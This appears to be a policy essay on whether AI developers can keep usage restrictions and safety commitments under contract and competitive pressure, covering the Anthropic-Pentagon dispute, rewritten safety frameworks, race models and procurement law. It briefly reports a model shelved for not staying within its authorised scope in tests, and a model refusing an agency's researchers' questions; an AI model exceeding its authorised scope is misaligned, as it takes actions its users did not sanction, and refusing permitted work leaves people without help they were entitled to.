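# Should AI developers be pressed to keep their ethical standards when commercial and government contracts pull the other way?

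## Safety commitments, usage restrictions and the ways to press a company

Companies that build large AI models publish rules about what customers may do with the models, and promises about how carefully they will build them. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the model Claude, turned down contract terms that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had insisted on. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". Late the next day, within hours of President Trump ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Many customers took sides, and Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT in app downloads for the first time, according to figures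 from the analytics firm Appfigures reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026). The dispute raises the general question of whether people should press AI developers to keep their ethical standards when contracts and rivals pull the other way.

A usage restriction is a developer's rule against certain uses of its model, set out in a public policy or a contract. Anthropic wanted to keep two. One prohibited using its model for mass domestic surveillance, which is large-scale monitoring of a country's own residents, including by combining data bought from brokers. The other prohibited using it for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved in the decision.

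A safety commitment is a developer's promise about how it will build, test, secure or withhold its models. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Usage restrictions limit what customers may do, while safety commitments bind the developer itself, so a company can hold firm on one and loosen the other. Anthropic did both in one week. On 24 February it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the pause promise, and two days later Amodei refused to loosen its usage restrictions. That week's praise for the company's firmness and accusations of backsliding were mostly about different documents.

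### Where a restriction sits, and who can change it

A developer can write a usage restriction into a public policy or a contract with a particular buyer, or build it into the model itself. The choice matters because different people can undo each kind of restriction.

Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude. Among other things, it bars users from tracking a person's movements or communications without consent and from designing weapons. Anthropic can change these rules by itself. Its commercial terms of March 2024 made the policy part of the customer's contract, but Anthropic (2024) kept the right to update it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, for example, replaced a blanket rule on political content with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting after users complained that the rule hindered policy research and civic education.

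A contract with a single buyer can depart from a company's public usage policy, so the policy alone doesn't show what a given agency may do. Anthropic allows itself to tailor restrictions for government customers when it judges the remaining limits adequate. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example. The criteria include the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces.

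Neither side can ordinarily change a signed contract alone. OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on domestic surveillance to their agreement three days after reaching it, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the change as joint work. The buyer has leverage before signing or at renewal. The Pentagon used it to demand "any lawful use" (variants are "all lawful purposes" and "lawful operational use"). This wording lets the buyer use a model for everything the law permits, unless other clauses set narrower limits.

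eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which relies on reporting by The Information, quotes a clause saying that Google's system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The same contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, so the company has little power to enforce that restriction.

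A more basic difficulty is that outsiders rarely see these contracts. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Hendrix (2026) in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that the country was arguing over a contract no one had seen. She also wondered how Anthropic would ever find out if someone were using its software for mass surveillance.

One answer to Duffy's worry is a technical safeguard, which is anything built into or around a model that blocks or detects forbidden use. Refusal training makes the model decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate model that scans requests and answers and flags or stops the forbidden ones. Either can work at the moment of use, before anyone has noticed a breach or consulted a lawyer.

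Whoever runs a model initially controls its safeguards, though a developer can give up that control in a deal. OpenAI says that its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only, that it runs and updates the classifiers itself, and that it has "full discretion" over them. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

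A military buyer may see the same feature as a defect. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier's products from specified government work. An appeals court upheld the designation that September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and found it reasonable to fear a refusal during an operation. In August, a district judge had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different statute.

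### Promises that a company can rewrite alone

Most of these limits are voluntary because legislators have not made them compulsory. Rosen argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that companies have used their policies to fill a gap that public institutions left open. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment, is internal policy, not law. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, told Hendrix that the Pentagon has never banned itself from developing fully autonomous weapons and has only set up a process for senior leaders to review them and decide whether to approve them. Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI as of April 2026.

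Safety commitments began the same way. Anthropic (2026) called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0. Anthropic's public log (2026) lists eight versions since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. Many of the edits are small, but version 3.0 was a rewrite. Anthropic kept its existing protections but changed some stronger measures from its own promises to recommendations for the whole industry. Competition was a major part of its stated reasons.

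A company can break or delete a published safety promise on its own. A buyer who holds a contractual right can refuse to give it up, or sue, but a member of the public who was reassured by a published framework generally can do neither. The main consequence for the company is damage to its reputation, which depends on whether anybody notices and minds. Williams and Freund thought the old pause promise was useful for this reason, since deploying a model in breach of it would have drawn heavy scrutiny. They also complain that under the new system Anthropic largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

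Still, the freedom to rewrite a framework also has a legitimate use. Anthropic points out that its models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 but could browse the web and operate computers by 2026. A company that could never amend its framework would be stuck with safeguards designed for older models. Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, but came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. That seems right, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the next promise.

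California's law SB 53 makes part of this compulsory. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains the very largest models must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The statute (copy hosted by CounselStack) also forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) notes that violations carry civil penalties.

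A California State Assembly committee analysis understandably called the bill "very light-touch". A company must have a framework and follow it while it is in effect, but the company still decides most of what goes in it. The frameworks concern catastrophic risk, so a ban on domestic surveillance appears to fall outside them.

### Exit and voice

Where the law leaves so much to the company, public pressure matters more. Public pressure is what people outside a company do to change its conduct, chiefly by buying, refusing to buy, voting and protesting. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, introduced the standard way to classify these acts. Exit means customers stop buying or members leave, so revenue or membership falls and managers look for the fault. Voice means people complain to the managers, to an authority above them, or to anyone who will listen.

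A company can easily count the customers who exit, but it can't easily learn why they left. Hirschman, quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*, wrote that a firm learns of its success or failure through "a set of statistics". An AI developer that loses subscribers has to guess whether they objected to a military contract or preferred a rival's product. Complaining takes more effort than leaving, but customers who complain give their reasons.

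Customers can use both exit and voice. Consumers can cancel or switch, as some did in early 2026, and business users can write to the company, as the users who disliked the rule on political content did. In that case, the complaints led to a looser restriction. The Pentagon is also a customer. It demanded new terms, which is voice, and threatened to drop Claude, which is exit. The supply chain risk designation is neither, since it also makes other customers leave, at least for the government work it covers.

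Voters can hardly exit without emigrating, so they depend on voice. They elect and lobby lawmakers, who are what Hirschman called an authority to which management is subordinate. Some voters gain a louder voice by spending money, for instance through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Companies and their investors can fund super PACs too.

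Staff and investors, who are closer to the company, also have a choice between exit and voice. An unhappy employee can quit or complain to the boss, as Lowenstein (2025) writes in an essay on Hirschman. More than 560 Google employees chose voice in April 2026, when they signed an open letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a classified military deal. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that news of the deal came out hours later. Investors can exit by selling their shares, an example that Policy Options uses. But a sale only transfers the shares to someone else and doesn't reduce the company's revenue, so investors with a seat on the board may do more by staying and arguing.

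Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. He began from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells his explanation that the commercial shippers, who would have complained loudest, had moved their cargo to the trucks, and that the managers of the subsidised state railway did not much mind losing them. Loyalty, his third term, matters because it keeps some people around to argue.

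AI developers differ from state railways, but the same two conditions could arise. If the users who care most about surveillance all leave one developer, those who remain will put less pressure on it. A company with patient investors or large government contracts may also be able to withstand the loss of subscription revenue.

### Three different demands

People who press a company do not all ask for the same thing, and much of the argument over AI developers goes astray here.

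Some people ask a company to keep its own promise. This is the most modest demand, since the company wrote the standard itself and can hardly object to being held to it. But it can be hard to establish what the company promised. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments with version 3.0. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in the older versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. They add that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. On that evidence, the complaint that Anthropic gave a false impression is stronger than the complaint that it broke the policy's written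 terms. This demand also cannot be used against a company that made no promises.

A different demand is that a company adopt a standard that others chose. The Google letter made this kind of demand if Google had never promised to stay out of classified military work. People who make such a demand need to argue for the standard itself, because the company can fairly ask why it should follow theirs. The Pentagon made the same kind of demand as a buyer when it wanted every developer to accept "any lawful use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought Anthropic was the one imposing its standard. In a post that Liang quotes, he accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

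The last demand is that a company accept a law. A law also binds the company's rivals, and the company cannot rewrite it under pressure. Duffy and Toh both want Congress to act, Duffy on the privacy of personal data and Toh on the use of force. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule", meant to give a human operator time to think before an AI weapon fires.

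A law would also change what "any lawful use" covers. Amodei complained that the government may now buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. If Congress banned such purchases, a contract for any lawful use would exclude them, and that part of Anthropic's restriction would be largely redundant.

A customer who dropped ChatGPT for Claude at the end of February 2026 could have had several different complaints. One is that OpenAI broke its word. OpenAI said it held the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and whether it kept to them depends on the contract's wording and on how well its safeguards work. Another is that OpenAI should have refused the deal, as Anthropic did, and the contract's wording can't settle that. A customer who wanted a ban on buying Americans' data in bulk should have taken that complaint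 to Congress.

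## How competition between developers weakens safety commitments

A developer that keeps a costly restriction bears the whole cost, and its rivals can take whatever business it turns away. AI companies now give this as a reason for loosening their promises. Theorists worked out this reasoning years earlier. The argument holds only under certain conditions, and outsiders can change some of them.

### The race to build AI first

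*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

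A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the trim gains it εse/μ. The trim also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but this costs the team something only where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams go on trimming until the gain equals the cost, at

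s = μ/(en),

or they take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. In the two-team case, each team would do twice as well if both took full precautions, but either could then gain by cutting back slightly. If they minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both would take full precautions and there would be no risk of disaster.

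In 2018 OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Such a commitment would lower the enmity between developers.

In the model, if every team knows every other team's capability, the leader bases its precautions on the size of its lead and takes almost none when a rival is close behind. This knowledge raises the chance of a disaster from 50% to 67% in the two-team example. The result suggests that close races are more dangerous. It is not an argument against publishing safety practices, because the shared information concerns only capability.

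An ordinary AI company is under less pressure than the model implies, because the model has a single finishing line and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that coming first isn't always an advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and see what regulators do. They wrote the paper at OpenAI and describe it as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

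They also argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because they suffer for their own failures through regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. These pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and the harm often falls on somebody else. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants rather than the court that bought it. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the company responsible can pay.

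Where these forces are too weak, careful development becomes a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest.

### A game with two firms

A small example with invented numbers makes the logic easier to check. Two firms both forbid some use of their models. A buyer who wants that use offers a contract worth 200. If the firms act alike, they split the work and get 100 each. If only one drops its restriction, it takes all 200. Dropping costs a firm 30 in conscience and in staff who leave or lose heart. One firm's payoffs are then:

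| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps | 100 | 0 |
| Firm drops | 170 | 70 |

A firm does better by dropping its restriction, whatever its rival does. It gets 170 instead of 100 if the rival keeps its restriction, and 70 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. The rival faces the same figures, so both firms drop their restrictions and get 70 each, although both would prefer the 100 they had before.

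Neither firm has to be cynical for this to happen. Each counts dropping its standards as a loss of 30 and drops them anyway. The combined loss from conscience and staff reaction would have to exceed 100, half the value of the contract, before those two concerns alone would lead a firm to keep its standards.

Trusting its rival doesn't give a firm a reason to keep its safety commitment either. Askell and colleagues compare the expected payoffs of the two choices, using p for the probability a firm assigns to its rival cooperating. In this game, keeping the commitment is worth 100p, and dropping it is worth 170p + 70(1 − p), or 100p + 70. Dropping it is therefore better by 70 for any value of p, even if the firm is certain its rival will cooperate.

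Repeated competition can help firms keep their safety restrictions. Suppose the same contract comes up every year, and each firm keeps its restriction until the other drops its own, then drops it permanently. A firm that drops its restriction now gains 70 once but loses 30 in every later year. It makes no net gain if it values each year's business at 70% or more of the previous year's. But this works only if each firm can see what the other has done, and military contracts are mostly secret. If a buyer is locked in to one supplier for a decade, the competition is also close to a single round.

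The model can also include customers who care about the restriction. A firm then loses L in other business if it is the only one to drop the restriction, and gains G if it is the only one to keep it. If the firms make the same choice, these customers have no reason to switch.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps | 100 | G |
| Firm drops | 170 − L | 70 |

If a rival keeps its restriction, a developer does better to keep its own only if L exceeds 70, because keeping yields 100 and dropping yields 170 − L. If the rival drops its restriction, keeping is better only if G exceeds 70. Both L and G must therefore exceed 70 for keeping to be the best choice whatever the rival does.

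Suppose dropping a safety restriction is worth 70 to a firm whatever its rival does, while keeping it is worth 100 if the rival keeps its own and 40 if the rival drops it. Two outcomes are then stable. If both firms have kept their restrictions, neither wants to be the first to drop them, and if both have dropped them, neither wants to be the first to go back, because too few customers would reward it. A firm should keep its restriction if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so a believable promise from the rival can change its decision.

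If only G exceeds 70, the market splits. One firm serves the buyer and the other serves the customers who object.

People who press AI companies tend to concentrate on L, by punishing the firm that lowered its standards. That can help keep standards in place, but it does little once every firm has lowered them, because customers have no better firm to switch to. Customers then have to show that they would reward the first firm to restore its standards. A law that binds both firms would give each of them 100 without any customers having to switch.

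The game doesn't show whether the restriction is worth keeping. Two shops in a price war would also both prefer to stop, but Askell and colleagues note that the public mostly gains from price wars. If the restriction keeps a buyer from a good use, competition that weakens it is useful. The Pentagon can make this argument about its own contracts. Rivals who agree to refuse a buyer the same thing may also violate antitrust law, which exists partly to stop firms from colluding against their customers.

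Industries have sometimes policed themselves successfully. Askell and colleagues contrast a body that inspects US nuclear plants with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which is generally considered less successful. They suggest the nuclear body may do better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The introduction to version 3.0 (2026) attributes the move away from that commitment to "a collective action problem". Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the company argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and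 the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

In the two-firm game, a firm that keeps its restriction only loses money, but Anthropic claims that keeping its promise would also hurt the public, because worse firms would take its place. That may be true, but every developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably think they are. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the pressure.

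Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic says its danger thresholds turned out much vaguer than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. A company that paused on such evidence would have had a weak case for asking others to pause too.

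Anthropic also complains of an anti-regulatory political climate and of requirements that no company could meet alone. Its example is the top security standard drawn up by RAND, a research institute, for protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from the most capable state attackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would face the same vague tests and unreachable standard, but it could wait without falling behind.

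Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a finding would trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. Any promise has this serious defect if whoever makes it also judges whether its conditions have been met.

As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it might lower if competitors did not match it. Since the rewrite, it starts from the protections it already has and will strengthen them if others do the same, or if it has a clear lead. It now only recommends some measures, including protecting model weights against theft by states.

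An appendix sets out when Anthropic still commits itself to delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, it will match their level of safety and delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a better protection that costs no more to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

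Anthropic's promises to delay apply when it has a comfortable lead or when its rivals are careful. They don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race model. The promise about careful rivals also requires strong evidence about all of them, so a single secretive competitor can leave Anthropic with no obligation to wait under that part of the policy.

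Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Zvi writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself, though he credits it for admitting this openly. Williams and Freund largely accept the collective action argument but still see a loss, because a company that paused would have credibly signaled serious danger and might have prompted others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, then defending the model's release anyway, would not have the same effect.

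Critics raise two further objections to Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework. The first is that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. The second is that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should have campaigned harder for regulation. The second objection is hard to answer because it follows from Anthropic's own reasoning.

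Competition had earlier strengthened safety commitments. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that some companies later added similar classifiers against biological weapons. It had hoped for this from the start and called it a "race to the top". It put its stronger protections in place in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. Companies seem willing to copy each other's safety measures while these are cheap, but Anthropic abandoned the promise that might have stopped it from releasing a model.

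Anthropic has since softened the impression that it will never pause on its own. On 2 April 2026 it added a statement, which it described as a clarification, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover, which is better than saying nothing but commits the company to very little.

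### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had given itself a similar freedom ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which sets out how it tests for and guards against severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

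The clause is easy to defend when a rival has already made a dangerous capability available to everybody, because blocking it in one's own model then protects few people and drives customers to the rival. The public acknowledgement also gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable and whether its own change added to the risk, and it would decide while losing business.

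The two companies' policies also make some protections depend on how other developers behave. OpenAI may relax its protections after one careless release by another developer, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals lapses if the company lacks good evidence about any one of the leading developers. The least careful developer near the front therefore has disproportionate influence on the others, which creates a risk of the race to the bottom that these policies were supposed to prevent.

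### When restraint was affordable

Some companies have nevertheless turned down money or held back a product. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests.

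Two things probably made the delay easier than the race model would suggest. OpenAI had begun rolling out the earlier GPT-6 Astra that same month, so it still had a flagship to sell while it postponed the successor. The fault would also have hurt OpenAI's own customers, so much of the harm from a bad release would have fallen on OpenAI itself. A business that gives an AI agent access to its systems does not want one that goes beyond its instructions, and it might well sue if the agent did damage.

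The case is weaker evidence about harms to people who aren't the developer's customers, because a model that helps someone build a weapon may still satisfy the customers who pay for it. OpenAI can also reverse its decision to shelve the release when its tests improve or when a competitor's launch makes waiting too expensive.

Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is the company's own figure, from a statement written to defend its record during its dispute with the Pentagon. He doesn't say what period the figure covers or how the company estimated it.

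If the figure of several hundred million dollars is roughly right, Anthropic made a real sacrifice, but it was well placed to do so. It later announced that it had raised $65 billion in a single funding round, about a hundred times as much. A company can go without some sales while investors value it that highly. A smaller developer that needed the revenue to pay for its next model would have found the same decision much harder.

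The refusal also fitted the company's other interests. Amodei notes that the Pentagon had designated some of these firms as Chinese Military Companies, and presents the decision as a defence of America's lead in AI. Anthropic was then selling to the US military and intelligence agencies, which would have approved of the decision. In the terms of the two-firm game, it gave up one buyer's contract and had reason to expect some G from another. The decision may still have been sincere, but we can learn little from it about what Anthropic would do if its principles conflicted with what its best customers wanted. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms that same week is a better test of that.

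### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Individual cases can mislead because companies publicize their sacrifices but not their lapses. Researchers have tried to measure the industry's overall record. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. They promised to make their products safe before release, secure their systems and earn public trust, and they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

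In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and most scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with no security. Some of the commitments were also vague about what they covered. The July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which a company behind the leaders could read as exempting all of its models. The September text used a different comparison. A low score may therefore mean that a company broke its commitment,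 kept it without publicly saying so, or made one too vague to break.

The scores also cannot show that competition was to blame. That would require comparing companies under more and less competitive pressure, or the same company before and after a rival caught up. Most of the direct evidence about motive comes from the companies themselves, and a company that wants to loosen a promise for its own convenience has an incentive to blame its rivals.

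The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. A panel of independent experts grades companies from A to F, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people.

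The index grades safety practices in general, so it is a poor guide to which developers keep their word. A developer that promised little and did a moderate amount could outscore one that promised a lot and did slightly less. The index is more useful to customers, who need to know whether they could switch to a more careful company. Judging by the grades, some companies are more careful than others, but even the leaders are mediocre.

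The 17% for protecting model weights is the most troubling of these numbers when developers are competing. Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals depends on strong evidence that all of them are careful, and security is a large part of being careful. Most of the companies that signed the White House commitments have published nothing that would let a rival check their security.

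## How governments use contracts and purchasing law against usage restrictions

A rival can only take the business that a developer turns away, but a government can buy elsewhere, write the same terms into every contract, forbid its contractors to use the developer's product, or order the developer to supply it. US officials used or threatened all of these measures in early 2026, mostly against Anthropic.

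### Choosing another supplier

An agency that dislikes a usage restriction can buy a different model without having to show that the supplier is dangerous or has done anything wrong. The supplier loses that agency's business, but it keeps its other customers and can bid again later.

The main limit is free speech law, which bars the government from ending a contract to punish the contractor for speaking out. Courts give the government more leeway as a buyer than as a lawmaker, weighing its practical needs against the contractor's right to speak. Judge Rita Lin sets out this rule in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, though Lin thought earlier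 cases had already settled that they couldn't.

A company that loses a contract because it refused a term has much less to complain about. Nobody in the Anthropic dispute denied that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Amodei called this the Pentagon's prerogative and offered to help it move to another provider. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

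Switching suppliers helps the buyer only if another developer has a good enough model and accepts the terms. When several developers have similarly capable models, one of them will probably accept.

### Standard contract clauses

A buyer can put the same term into every contract and refuse to negotiate over it. Any company that wants to sell to that buyer then has to accept the term, even if it conflicts with the company's public usage policy. This avoids slow, separate negotiations with suppliers, each of which may ask for its own exceptions.

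The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to override usage restrictions in contracts for civilian agencies. It first circulated a draft clause on AI and government data in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another draft followed on 6 March, three days after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In that draft, GSA claimed an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose throughout the contract, regardless of the company's usual commercial licence. Venable, in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), notes that Anthropic had objected to the same condition in its dispute with the Pentagon.

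A developer that refused the clause would have lost its sales through GSA contracts, including the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that many agencies buy from. It would have kept its private customers, but its rivals would have been tempted to sign, as in the two-firm game.

Contractors objected strongly, and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* lists their four main complaints: the clause covered almost any use of AI by a contractor doing GSA work, it banned foreign AI components (even open-source data and research), it gave the government an unlimited licence, and GSA was introducing it informally instead of through the usual rulemaking. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, postponed the clause, and published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register on 17 June.

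In the June draft, GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that GSA replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for models from US companies. GSA also promised contractors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before it ended their contracts for cause. Jenner & Block's list of complaints doesn't mention surveillance or weapons, so GSA may have dropped the licence for ordinary commercial reasons, but the change still benefited developers that wanted to keep their usage restrictions.

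GSA planned a public listening session for 14 July and took comments on the new draft until 3 August. Parker Poe (2026) reported that GSA might then adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a deviation (an authorised departure from its existing purchasing rules), or both. The June text was a proposal that GSA could still change.

### Barring a supplier

A government can also bar a company from selling to it altogether. It ordinarily does this by suspending or debarring the company, and it must follow set procedures that protect the company. Congress has created faster procedures for products that might endanger national security systems.

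In 2010, Congress passed a law on military suppliers because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The law, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems such as those used for intelligence, command of forces, or weapons. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered.

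The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives similar powers to executive agencies generally. Steptoe explains that they can use it to exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as direct contracts.

Congress defined the danger differently in the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

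A bar also applies to contractors' government work, and a contractor may find it easier to drop the product everywhere than to keep government and private work separate. But section 3252 doesn't let the secretary exclude the supplier from other agencies or forbid contractors from dealing with it in unrelated business.

### Ordering a company to supply its product

The harshest method is to force a company to supply the government. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other work. The government pays for what it orders, but a company that wilfully refuses a valid order commits a crime.

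It isn't clear that the act would let the government remove a usage restriction. The rules for these priority orders let a company refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions were regular terms, since Amodei says its Pentagon contracts had never included the uses they forbid.

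The government could reply that it wanted a product Anthropic already sold. According to Lin, the restrictions on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Ignoring those restrictions wouldn't require Anthropic to make anything new. If Claude Gov itself refused a task, though, the government might have to order the company to train a different model, which is harder to describe as filling an order. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did, so the case produced no ruling on these questions.

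### From a $200 million contract to a ban

The Pentagon seemed satisfied with Anthropic before the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov had a looser usage policy that allowed even offensive cyber operations but always contained the two restrictions later in dispute. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

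That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Judge Lin found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping two. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

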